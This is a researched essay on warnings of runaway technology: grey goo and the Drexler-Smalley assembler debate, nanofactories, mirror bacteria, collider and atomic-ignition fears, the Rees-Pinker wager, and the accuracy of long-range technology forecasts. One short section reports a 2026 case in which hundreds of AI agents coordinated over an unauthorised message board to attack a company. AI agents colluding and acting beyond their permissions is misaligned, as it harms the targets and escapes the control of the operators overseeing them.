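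Living matter would supply the machines with both carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock contains far too little energy. The scarcest ingredient would be sulphur, which makes up 4% to 8% of the designs Freitas examined but only 0.2% of the human body. Gathering enough could make copying up to 41 times slower. Even then, 109 doublings would take only about five days, and a designer could use less sulphur.

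Waste heat is a much tighter limit. Drexler had estimated that foreseeable methods of molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules per kilogram built. For 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth's surface were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space. Shedding the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Replicators could work faster only by making the planet hotter. The table gives Freitas's minimum times for the final doubling, when the machines produce the most heat.

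| Average surface temperature | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C above his starting point) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |

To keep their heat from warming the Earth's surface above 27°C, replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds would have to slow down after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings would then take about seven months. Slower replicators would be harder to detect by their heat, but people would have more time to find them by taking samples. Below some rate between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year, plants might grow back as fast as the replicators consumed them.

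Freitas's figure of 20 months is probably too long. He calculated that burning all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed for that figure, so replicators that lived on biomass would run out of fuel before they finished. If they needed less energy, they could finish in about four months. That would still be slow enough to notice, especially since climatologists can detect changes much smaller than 4°C. A thousandfold saving in energy, shown in the right-hand column of the table, is more worrying because it would remove nearly all the warning time. Drexler thought such a saving might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

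Another of Freitas's scenarios also leaves little time to respond. Machines about half a micrometre across might float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Starting from one machine, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days. Instruments then in use would detect them about three and a half hours before darkness, though better dust monitors might find them sooner. Freitas proposed catching them with nanorobots that carry nets. Launched from a million sites, these could sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. He claims in his abstract that every scenario appears to allow early detection and effective defence, but this defence would require stocking a million sites with nanorobots that nobody knows how to build.

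Freitas thought grey goo was highly unlikely to start by accident, because designing a machine that can eat almost anything would take long, deliberate work. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on using non-biological hardware to build artificial life that forages for itself, along with satellite monitoring for hot spots and research on defences. Freitas and Merkle later summarised his result as showing that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop.

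### Smalley, Drexler and the fingers

Freitas assumed that assemblers could work. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that they could not. He reasoned that to place one atom, an assembler would also have to control the surrounding atoms, using a separate finger for each. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release what they held.

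*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men debated the question. Drexler called the fingers a straw man. He wrote that he had proposed using machines to bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and had never proposed fingers that handle atoms one at a time. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without them. His complaint was largely fair, although his 1986 book had invited the misunderstanding by describing assembly "atom by atom (or group by group)". Some critics also said he had proposed a machine that could make anything. Freitas and Merkle point out that the book says assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and that it uses "universal assembler" only in a heading.

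Smalley then changed his argument. He argued that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water and could make little beyond the materials of living things, which do not include steel or silicon crystals. If they worked without water, Drexler was relying on a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley overstated the limits of enzymes, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in organic solvents with almost no water.

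Drexler answered that a factory needs neither enzymes nor a solvent. In a liquid, molecules meet at random. Conveyors and arms could instead bring chosen molecules together and keep everything else apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already make metals, diamond and semiconductors by reactions outside living things, and he expected to guide similar reactions mechanically. He cited the calculations in his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, which in his view had withstood a decade of scrutiny.

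Smalley made his best argument in his final letter. He granted that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction, but said it will seldom be the one you want, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. Drexler had advised choosing different conditions or a different product when a reaction goes wrong. Smalley replied that the reactions that would work reliably might make "a very, very short list", perhaps far too short for building an assembler.

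Neither Drexler nor Smalley could settle by argument whether dry machines made of diamond could copy themselves. Living cells prove that molecular machines can do so, but cells are soft and work in water, so they don't prove that dry diamond machines would work. Smalley had identified this gap in the evidence, but he treated it as proof that such machines were impossible.

To have an even chance of placing a billion atoms without a mistake, an assembler could make no more than about one error in 1.4 billion steps. A good design could tolerate some mistakes, but nobody has built such a machine, so nobody has measured its error rate.

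Both men also had practical interests at stake, though these are not evidence of who was right about the chemistry. Smalley was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology, and he feared that frightening stories would endanger it. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, attributed Smalley's attack to worries about government money. Drexler wanted the government to fund a coordinated programme to build what Smalley considered impossible.

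An article in The New Atlantis claimed that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas in detail. That may be true, but an untested design can survive criticism for years. Drexler had asked for an independent review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council provided something close to one. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the kind of system he proposed, and called for experiments.

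Experiments have since shown that single steps are possible. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope probe to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had debated Drexler's proposals in his own *Nanotechnology*, later led a British project to test them. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth with a probe. These results count against the claim that mechanical force can't do precise chemistry, but they are still far from the millions of different steps needed to build a machine.

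### Factories that cannot run away

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that even if assemblers worked, there would be no need to risk grey goo. They proposed factories fixed in place instead of free-floating replicators. Drexler summed up the message by saying that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves.

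Phoenix had already sketched such a factory in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*. Each production module holds several thousand tiny fabricators that make small parts, and larger machinery joins these into bigger parts until the product is big enough to use. The factory can also make the parts for another factory. If that took a day, one factory could become a billion in thirty days, provided people supplied every new one with power, purified chemicals and instructions. Production could therefore grow exponentially even though no machine could survive outdoors.

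Free-floating replicators also make poor factory equipment because each would have to carry its own computer, instructions and means of finding food, all of which a factory can provide centrally. Freitas had mentioned a similar safeguard in 2000, the "broadcast architecture", in which machines receive their instructions from outside and cannot act without them.

This was a change of emphasis for Drexler, who had warned in 1986 that the world could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers. Bad publicity does not fully explain the change, because *Nanosystems* had described desktop factories eight years before Joy's essay. The argument is much stronger against accidents than against malice. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a runaway replicator on purpose, although it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it, and they wanted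 governments to ban it. They worried more about the ordinary weapons that such factories could produce.

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reached a similar conclusion about regulation for different reasons. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at a workshop for the academies' joint study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report, published in July 2004, was more cautious. It said that nobody had any idea how to make a self-replicating mechanical machine at any scale, and that regulators need not worry about one without evidence to the contrary. The academies recommended focusing instead on nanoparticles and nanotubes, because companies were already making them and little was known about their effects on health.

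### When assemblers were supposed to arrive

People asked Drexler for a date almost from the start. Reason's *It's a Small, Small World* reports that then-Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing when nanotechnology would happen, and that Drexler hated predicting how long people would take to do something. Other forecasts were more definite.

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Status in late 2026 |
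|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: assemblers make almost any material | 1986 to 1992 | "A few decades" | Not achieved; too vague to fail on a particular date |
| A prediction in *Wired*: a million supercomputers could fit in a pocket | 1993 | About 2015 | Passed unfulfilled |
| The range of predictions for an assembler | 1996 | 2011 to 2046 | Still open |
| Kurzweil: molecular assembly helps to overcome poverty and disease | 2003 | The 2020s | Still open, but no assembler exists |

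The wording of Drexler's forecast comes from MIT Technology Review, and the *Wired* prediction comes from Elon University's database. The *Wired* prediction was that devices would shrink to the size of molecules. They did not, and a good phone in 2025 could do arithmetic about as fast as several dozen of the best supercomputers of 1993, rather than a million. Willett (1996), in *Nanotechnology 1996*, reported a range of 15 to 50 years, which he called another way of saying that nobody knew. Kurzweil's forecast (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, could still come true by the end of 2029, but it requires working assemblers early enough for people to use them.

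In *Ten-Year Assembler Timeline and Weather Forecast*, Phoenix (2002) refused to give a date, saying that too many things could cause delays. His caution looks better than the forecasts, though he gave no date that could turn out to be wrong.

By late 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a molecular assembler or a nanofactory. Companies sell many products labelled as nanotechnology, but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning probe microscopes do not let a user program a machine to build large objects with every atom in its intended place.

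Scanning probes come closest to Drexler's picture of an arm that moves atoms. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. But even a probe that placed one atom a second would need 32 years to build a billion-atom assembler, which Drexler expected to copy itself in 17 minutes.

Scientists have also made molecular structures that replicate. In 2017 a group at New York University reported rafts of folded DNA that multiplied exponentially. The researchers had to supply ready-made pieces and drive every round of copying with heat and ultraviolet light, so a raft outside the tube could not copy itself.

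Progress has been slow partly because few people have tried to build an assembler. According to The New Atlantis, American politicians who voted for nanotechnology money had Drexler's vision in mind, but most of the funding went to new materials and other nearer-term goals. Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded, in notes of a conversation with Drexler and the scientist Adam Marblestone, that a US Department of Energy official had asked the two men for a paper on research that could lay the foundations for atomically precise manufacturing. Thirty years after *Engines of Creation*, they were still planning the early research. Drexler can reasonably answer that nobody funded the coordinated programme he wanted, but that does not excuse his dates, since a forecaster has to predict whether people will pay for a technology as well as whether it can work.

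### Impossible, avoidable or never built?

Smalley told the public that grey goo could never exist. He may have been right about machines made of diamond, but nobody has proved it. Bacteria copy themselves at a similar scale, so physics does not rule out tiny replicators in general. The stronger technical objection is that a machine able to consume almost anything would probably be slower and much harder to design than Drexler's replicator in its chemical bath.

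Phoenix and Drexler made a good case that engineers could avoid grey goo by keeping the machinery in factories. But nobody has had to make that choice yet, so their safe design does not explain why grey goo has not happened. Researchers did not adopt relinquishment, so Joy's call for it does not explain this either.

Grey goo has not happened because nobody has developed the technology it needs. This counts against people who, like Joy, expected the breakthrough by about 2020, but not against the still untested warning that free-living assemblers would be dangerous if somebody built them. Some biologists now have a similar fear about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of life's usual molecules, which could multiply without anybody inventing an assembler.

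## How have other warnings of runaway technology turned out?

None of the best-known warnings of runaway technology from the 1940s to 2008 came true. Physicists calculated that an atomic bomb could not set fire to the air and that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth, and neither disaster has happened. Biologists restricted their experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) and later decided that they had overestimated the danger. More recent cases are harder to judge. The outcome of Martin Rees's wager on a man-made biological disaster depends on how Covid-19 began, which nobody has established, and the warnings about mirror bacteria and uncontrolled AI agents remain unresolved.

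| Warning | What people feared | Evidence at the time | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945 | A fire that spreads through the whole atmosphere | Calculations from nuclear physics | Checked the calculations, then tested the bomb | No ignition in more than 500 explosions in the air |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975 | New diseases or infectious cancers | Plausible guesses, but no illnesses | Paused, then worked under strict rules and later relaxed them | No known epidemic |
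| Particle colliders, 1999 to 2008 | Destruction of the Earth | Theory, and the survival of the Moon and stars | Reviewed the risk and went ahead | No harm |
| Rees's wager, 2017 | A biological attack or accident with a million casualties | General trends in biotechnology | Nothing in response to the wager | Covid-19 was large enough, but its origin is disputed |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Untreatable infections in people, animals and plants | Extrapolation from known biology | Scientists gave up the goal and some funders ruled it out | Nobody has made one |
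| AI agents acting without permission | Loss of human control | Tests and, since July 2026, a real attack | Investigated, and called for mandatory testing | Still open |

### The bomb and the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the fire spread around the world. Hans Bethe doubted this at once, and Emil Konopinski later worked on the problem with Teller at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on an online physics forum, Bethe recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

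The calculation compares the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses as radiation, because the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded in a 1946 report that the losses were always greater, even if nitrogen reacted far more readily than anyone had reason to think. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and even if one did, a further loss of energy from electrons to light would make a chain reaction impossible. They still wanted more work on the subject, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

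This report was written up after the first bomb test in July 1945, though popular accounts sometimes place it earlier, so people at the test had to rely on earlier versions of the calculation. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists already knew that ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. The chance of three in a million in Joy's essay seems to come from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than that.

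The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but weapons scientists have made serious mistakes in similar work. In 1954 designers at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A 2.5-fold error would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in the 1946 report, though that factor applied only at temperatures the bombs could not reach.

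### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Biologists in 1975 had no calculation like Konopinski's. A few years earlier, Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments with tumour viruses and with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance.

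About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how research on genetically altered microbes should proceed. The research had not made anyone ill, but nobody could predict from first principles how an altered microbe would behave. The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

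A government team then tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The rules loosened from the late 1970s, companies were selling insulin from modified bacteria by the early 1980s, and the technique spread to thousands of laboratories without causing any known epidemic. The later years are more informative, because special precautions cannot explain the safety of experiments done without them. They are evidence that ordinary genetic engineering was less dangerous than it had seemed, but much weaker evidence about experiments that deliberately make a germ more harmful.

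Asilomar is also a limited precedent for the relinquishment that Joy wanted. The scientists paused most of the work for months and expected to resume it. The pause was easier to keep because few laboratories had the technique and many depended on the same public funders.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, newspapers reported that the machine might destroy the Earth. One fear was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Another was that it would create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert whatever it touched into more of itself, much as grey goo would. A third was that a collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, and that the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light.

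The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review these fears. Besides theoretical arguments, they pointed out that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the same reasoning for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider, which it switched on in September 2008. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match that machine's most energetic collisions. CERN's reviewers estimated that enough such particles had hit the Earth to repeat the collider's entire programme about 100,000 times.

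The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target. Anything it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the planet, whereas two beams that meet head-on can produce something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this objection in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast microscopic black hole. Astronomers can see very old ones. If cosmic-ray collisions made black holes that quickly consumed their surroundings, those stars should no longer exist.

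Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought that some of the earlier reassurances were too weak for the stakes. One team had used astronomical evidence to put the chance of disaster at Brookhaven below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. With a world population of six billion, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, which would be unacceptable in any other physics experiment. A risk that sounds negligible for one person may therefore matter when it applies to everyone at once. The true risk may have been far lower, since the theoretical arguments did not depend on that limit.

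A small calculated probability is also reliable only if the calculation is right, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out about the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the chance of disaster is one in a billion according to an argument. If one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the total chance is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

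Neither collider did any harm, and both ran for well over a decade. Nobody changed the experiments much because of the warnings, so the warnings weren't the reason no harm occurred.

### Rees's wager with Pinker

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, shared Joy's fear that small groups would gain the power to cause enormous harm. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he predicted that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, but the wager counts casualties, not just deaths. The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* reports that, for Rees to win, a single case of bioterror or bioerror must cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and those six months must begin by the end of 2020. According to the writer Bob Ostertag, bioerror means an accident with the same effect as a terror attack, and the casualties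 should ideally include people who need hospital treatment.

Covid-19 met the numerical test, since more than a million people died of it in the second half of 2020 alone. The wager therefore depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins the $400 if it escaped during research, and Pinker wins if it passed naturally from animals to people.

UnHerd reported that the wager's period had ended without a settlement. Rees (2021) returned to the wager that June in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, published in the *New Statesman*, with the result still open. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, expected that Rees would have to pay but thought this would probably be the wrong outcome. Later investigations have not settled the origin of Covid-19. In 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group leaned towards an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident, while the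 CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin with low confidence.

Betting is supposed to make vague warnings testable. The terms Ostertag gives for the bet specify whose casualty figures count but not who decides what caused the casualties, and deciding the cause turned out to be the difficult part.

A smaller bioerror may have happened long before the wager. In 1977 a strain of influenza almost identical to one from about 1950 reappeared and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. If they are right, the error came two years after Asilomar and did not involve recombinant DNA.

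### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of their important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might have little effect on it.

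A group of scientists warned about mirror organisms in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Several had previously hoped to make such organisms themselves. IFLScience quotes their statement that they were "initially skeptical" about the danger but now believed that mirror organisms should not be created. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

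The evidence is weaker than it was for the atmosphere or the colliders, because no mirror bacteria are known to exist in nature. A mirror bacterium could probably find food, since some nutrients have no handedness, but it could use fewer nutrients than its natural rivals. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against it. Ireland reports more doubt about whether it could evade the immune system, which already encounters sugar chains of varying handedness. Researchers can test some of these points with separate mirror molecules, without building a living cell. It is harder to test safely whether a mirror bacterium would spread unchecked. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* concedes that nobody could confirm this without making one.

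Scientists had warned about the danger long before 2024, in *Science* in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation made two grants to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The grants totaled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

The second warning had much more effect. ZME Science reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who co-wrote it, stopped her own work on mirror cells. A conference at the Institut Pasteur in June 2025 concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. A statement from a 2025 meeting on the future of biotechnology, held in the spirit of the original Asilomar conference, also opposed creating them unless research convincingly showed that they would pose no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and several American funders ruled out paying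 for the work.

Governments and international bodies followed in 2026. In March, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and asked for a global forum to define red lines. In July, ASPR (2026), the preparedness agency of the US health department, classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal funding. The US government had been funding work on mirror cells seven years earlier. The CITI Program, a provider of research training, explains that the rule does not ban privately funded research. There is also no binding worldwide ban.

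This is closer to relinquishment than anything that followed Joy's essay. It has also been unusually easy so far, because scientists saw little benefit in a complete mirror organism and did not believe that anybody was trying to make one. Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome would make them cheaper to produce, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers doubt the wisdom of raising alarms and asking for moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible.

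Research on synthetic cells has meanwhile continued to advance. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was made of ordinary molecules and was not fully alive, but similar methods might one day work with mirror molecules.

### AI agents that act without permission

People have long feared that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would go beyond what their operators allow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

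In September, Singapore's prime minister and 21 other world leaders signed a non-binding statement on advanced AI, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. They asked for mandatory tests before companies deploy the technology, independent evaluators, and shared reports of serious incidents.

This case differs from the others because part of what people feared has already happened. The attack is strong evidence that agents can work together in ways they weren't permitted to. It is much weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, since people were still able to stop the agents and investigate them.

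### A study of false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, examined 88 supposed cases of regulators acting on warnings that proved baseless. It found only four genuine false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, the maize disease southern corn leaf blight, and the American swine flu scare of 1976. The Nature Institute also reports this result. If such false alarms were common, that would be a reason to discount new warnings.

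The study examined 88 accusations of false alarm, so it measures how often such accusations are justified. Its figure of 84 out of 88 is not the share of all warnings that come true. The European Environment Agency counts a case as a false positive only if governments regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. The fear of colliders would not qualify, however baseless it was, because no government stopped the machines.

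Most of the agency's cases concern hazards to health and the environment, such as chemicals and pollution. People or animals have usually been exposed already, so evidence builds up as they fall ill, and regulators can still prevent much of the further harm. With a warning of extinction, regulators have no such series of smaller injuries to learn from.

Swine flu is the closest of the four to a runaway process. After an outbreak at an army base, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. False alarms can do damage, even if they are rarer than critics claim.

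### Why the cases do not give a base rate

Dividing the number of disasters by the number of warnings in these cases would not give a reliable base rate (the share of similar past cases in which something happened) for judging the next warning.

Some warnings lead people to prevent the predicted harm. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer has begun to recover, so the warning should not be counted as a failed prediction. But anyone whose predicted disaster does not happen can claim to have averted it. That claim should be checked against what people did and whether it affected the cause. The claim is false for the colliders, which went ahead, and for the population forecast of 1960, which had little to do with the later fall in births. For recombinant DNA, it may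 be partly true of the first few years.

The selection of cases is also biased. People remember the warnings about atmospheric ignition and particle colliders because the feared outcome was spectacular and the scientists were famous. Nobody has a complete list of the warnings that attracted little attention, whether sound or foolish. Warnings that came true tend to appear in histories of the disaster. In the 1920s, for example, public health scientists correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people on a large scale, but lists of technological doomsayers rarely include them.

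A further problem is that nobody would be left to record an extinction. The website that hosts Rees's wager also lists a prediction that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth by 2018, but nobody could have collected on a bet that it would. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each take three gambles, with a 20% chance of extinction each time. About 512 would survive (0.8³ = 0.512), and historians in all of them would record three false alarms. If the chance were one in a million instead, almost all 1,000 would survive, and their historians would also record three false alarms.

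Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence. Some argue that it should, because people are more likely to be alive if the gambles were safe. But in this example, surviving all three is only about twice as likely if the gambles were safe as if they were dangerous (1 divided by 0.512). Evidence from elsewhere can be stronger. Even if the Earth had survived by luck, people could still look at old neutron stars for evidence about black holes. The problem also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors, so forecasters cannot use it to excuse a failed forecast of a million casualties.

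## How accurate are technology forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead?

Researchers who have scored technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the spread comes from differences in scoring rules, so the same forecast could pass in one study and fail in another. Forecasts about computers and communication have usually done better than the rest. Individual futurists are even harder to grade. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, while a critic gives him 7%.

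### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding text of futurology. It lists a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list after the deadline.

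Muehlhauser describes the five-point scale in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A mark of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, and 3 one that had not come true but still might. Marks of 4 and 5 were for wrong or absurd predictions. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. Cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

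Averaging the marks can produce odd results. If four experts give a forecast 1 and four give it 3, the forecast passes with an average of 2, although half the panel thinks it hasn't come true. If seven give it 2 and one gives it 3, it fails with an average of 2.125, although seven of the eight think it has come true. Muehlhauser guesses that a better statistic would not change the overall result much, but the exact figure of 45% deserves little weight.

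Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean several things. But they also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean an 83% chance, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. On this reading, which Muehlhauser favours, they expected more than 83 successes and got about 45.

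### How accuracy falls with distance

Kahn and Wiener's list has a single deadline, so it can't show whether shorter-range forecasts would have done better. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made over different periods. The paper was part of a project by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts on the project first checked 310 forecasts. For a larger study in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 against later evidence.

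Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, on either side of that year, according to Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 would pass if the event came between 1987 and 1993, and one made that same year for 2000 would pass if it came between 1994 and 2006.

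About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those made eleven or more years ahead did. The rule allows distant forecasts a wider window, so the drop does not come from holding twenty-year forecasts to the same precision as five-year ones. Kott and Perconti report that the researchers removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% describes forecasts of about eleven to twenty years and may overstate the success rate of longer ones.

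Fye and colleagues examined nine features of each forecast and found that only its time horizon and the forecaster's method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But New Space Economy reports that the analysts who studied the larger sample could not build a model to predict which forecasts would be accurate.

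### Why military forecasts scored 76%

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found far greater accuracy over a longer period. They took 81 statements about ground warfare from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Nearly all were about 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements independently, skipping subjects outside their expertise, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half right.

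The military forecasts were judged by a looser rule, so their higher score doesn't mean that military writers forecast five times as well as everyone else. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. The technology didn't have to be widely adopted, and it still counted if it arrived early. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would appear by 2020, and a working version first appeared in 2005. The forecast succeeds under this rule but fails under the 30% rule, which requires a date between about 2013 and 2027.

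Some of the forecasts were also easy. One, from a book published in 2000, was that a tank munition would be laser-guided. Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s, so by the study's rule the forecast had come true before the book was published. The author may have had a more advanced weapon in mind, but the judges received only a short statement without that detail. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, which turned some cautious remarks into flat predictions and made them harder to get right.

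Kott and Perconti mention a smaller study that allows a comparison with guessing. In 1981 researchers wrote eighteen scenarios for mental health care over the next thirty years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the eighteen predictions (72%) were right. Tossing a coin for each scenario would give nine right on average, and thirteen or more about 5% of the time. The result is modest evidence of skill from a very small sample.

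### What makes old forecasts hard to mark

Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and concluded that there was little of value to learn from it. Vague wording was one of the main reasons. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the date this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

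Even a precise forecast can be marked right or wrong depending on how strictly the judge treats its deadline. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 that year and reached 380 in 2005. A judge who takes the deadline literally would mark the forecast wrong, but one who applies the 30% rule would mark it right, since any year from 1992 to 2008 would count.

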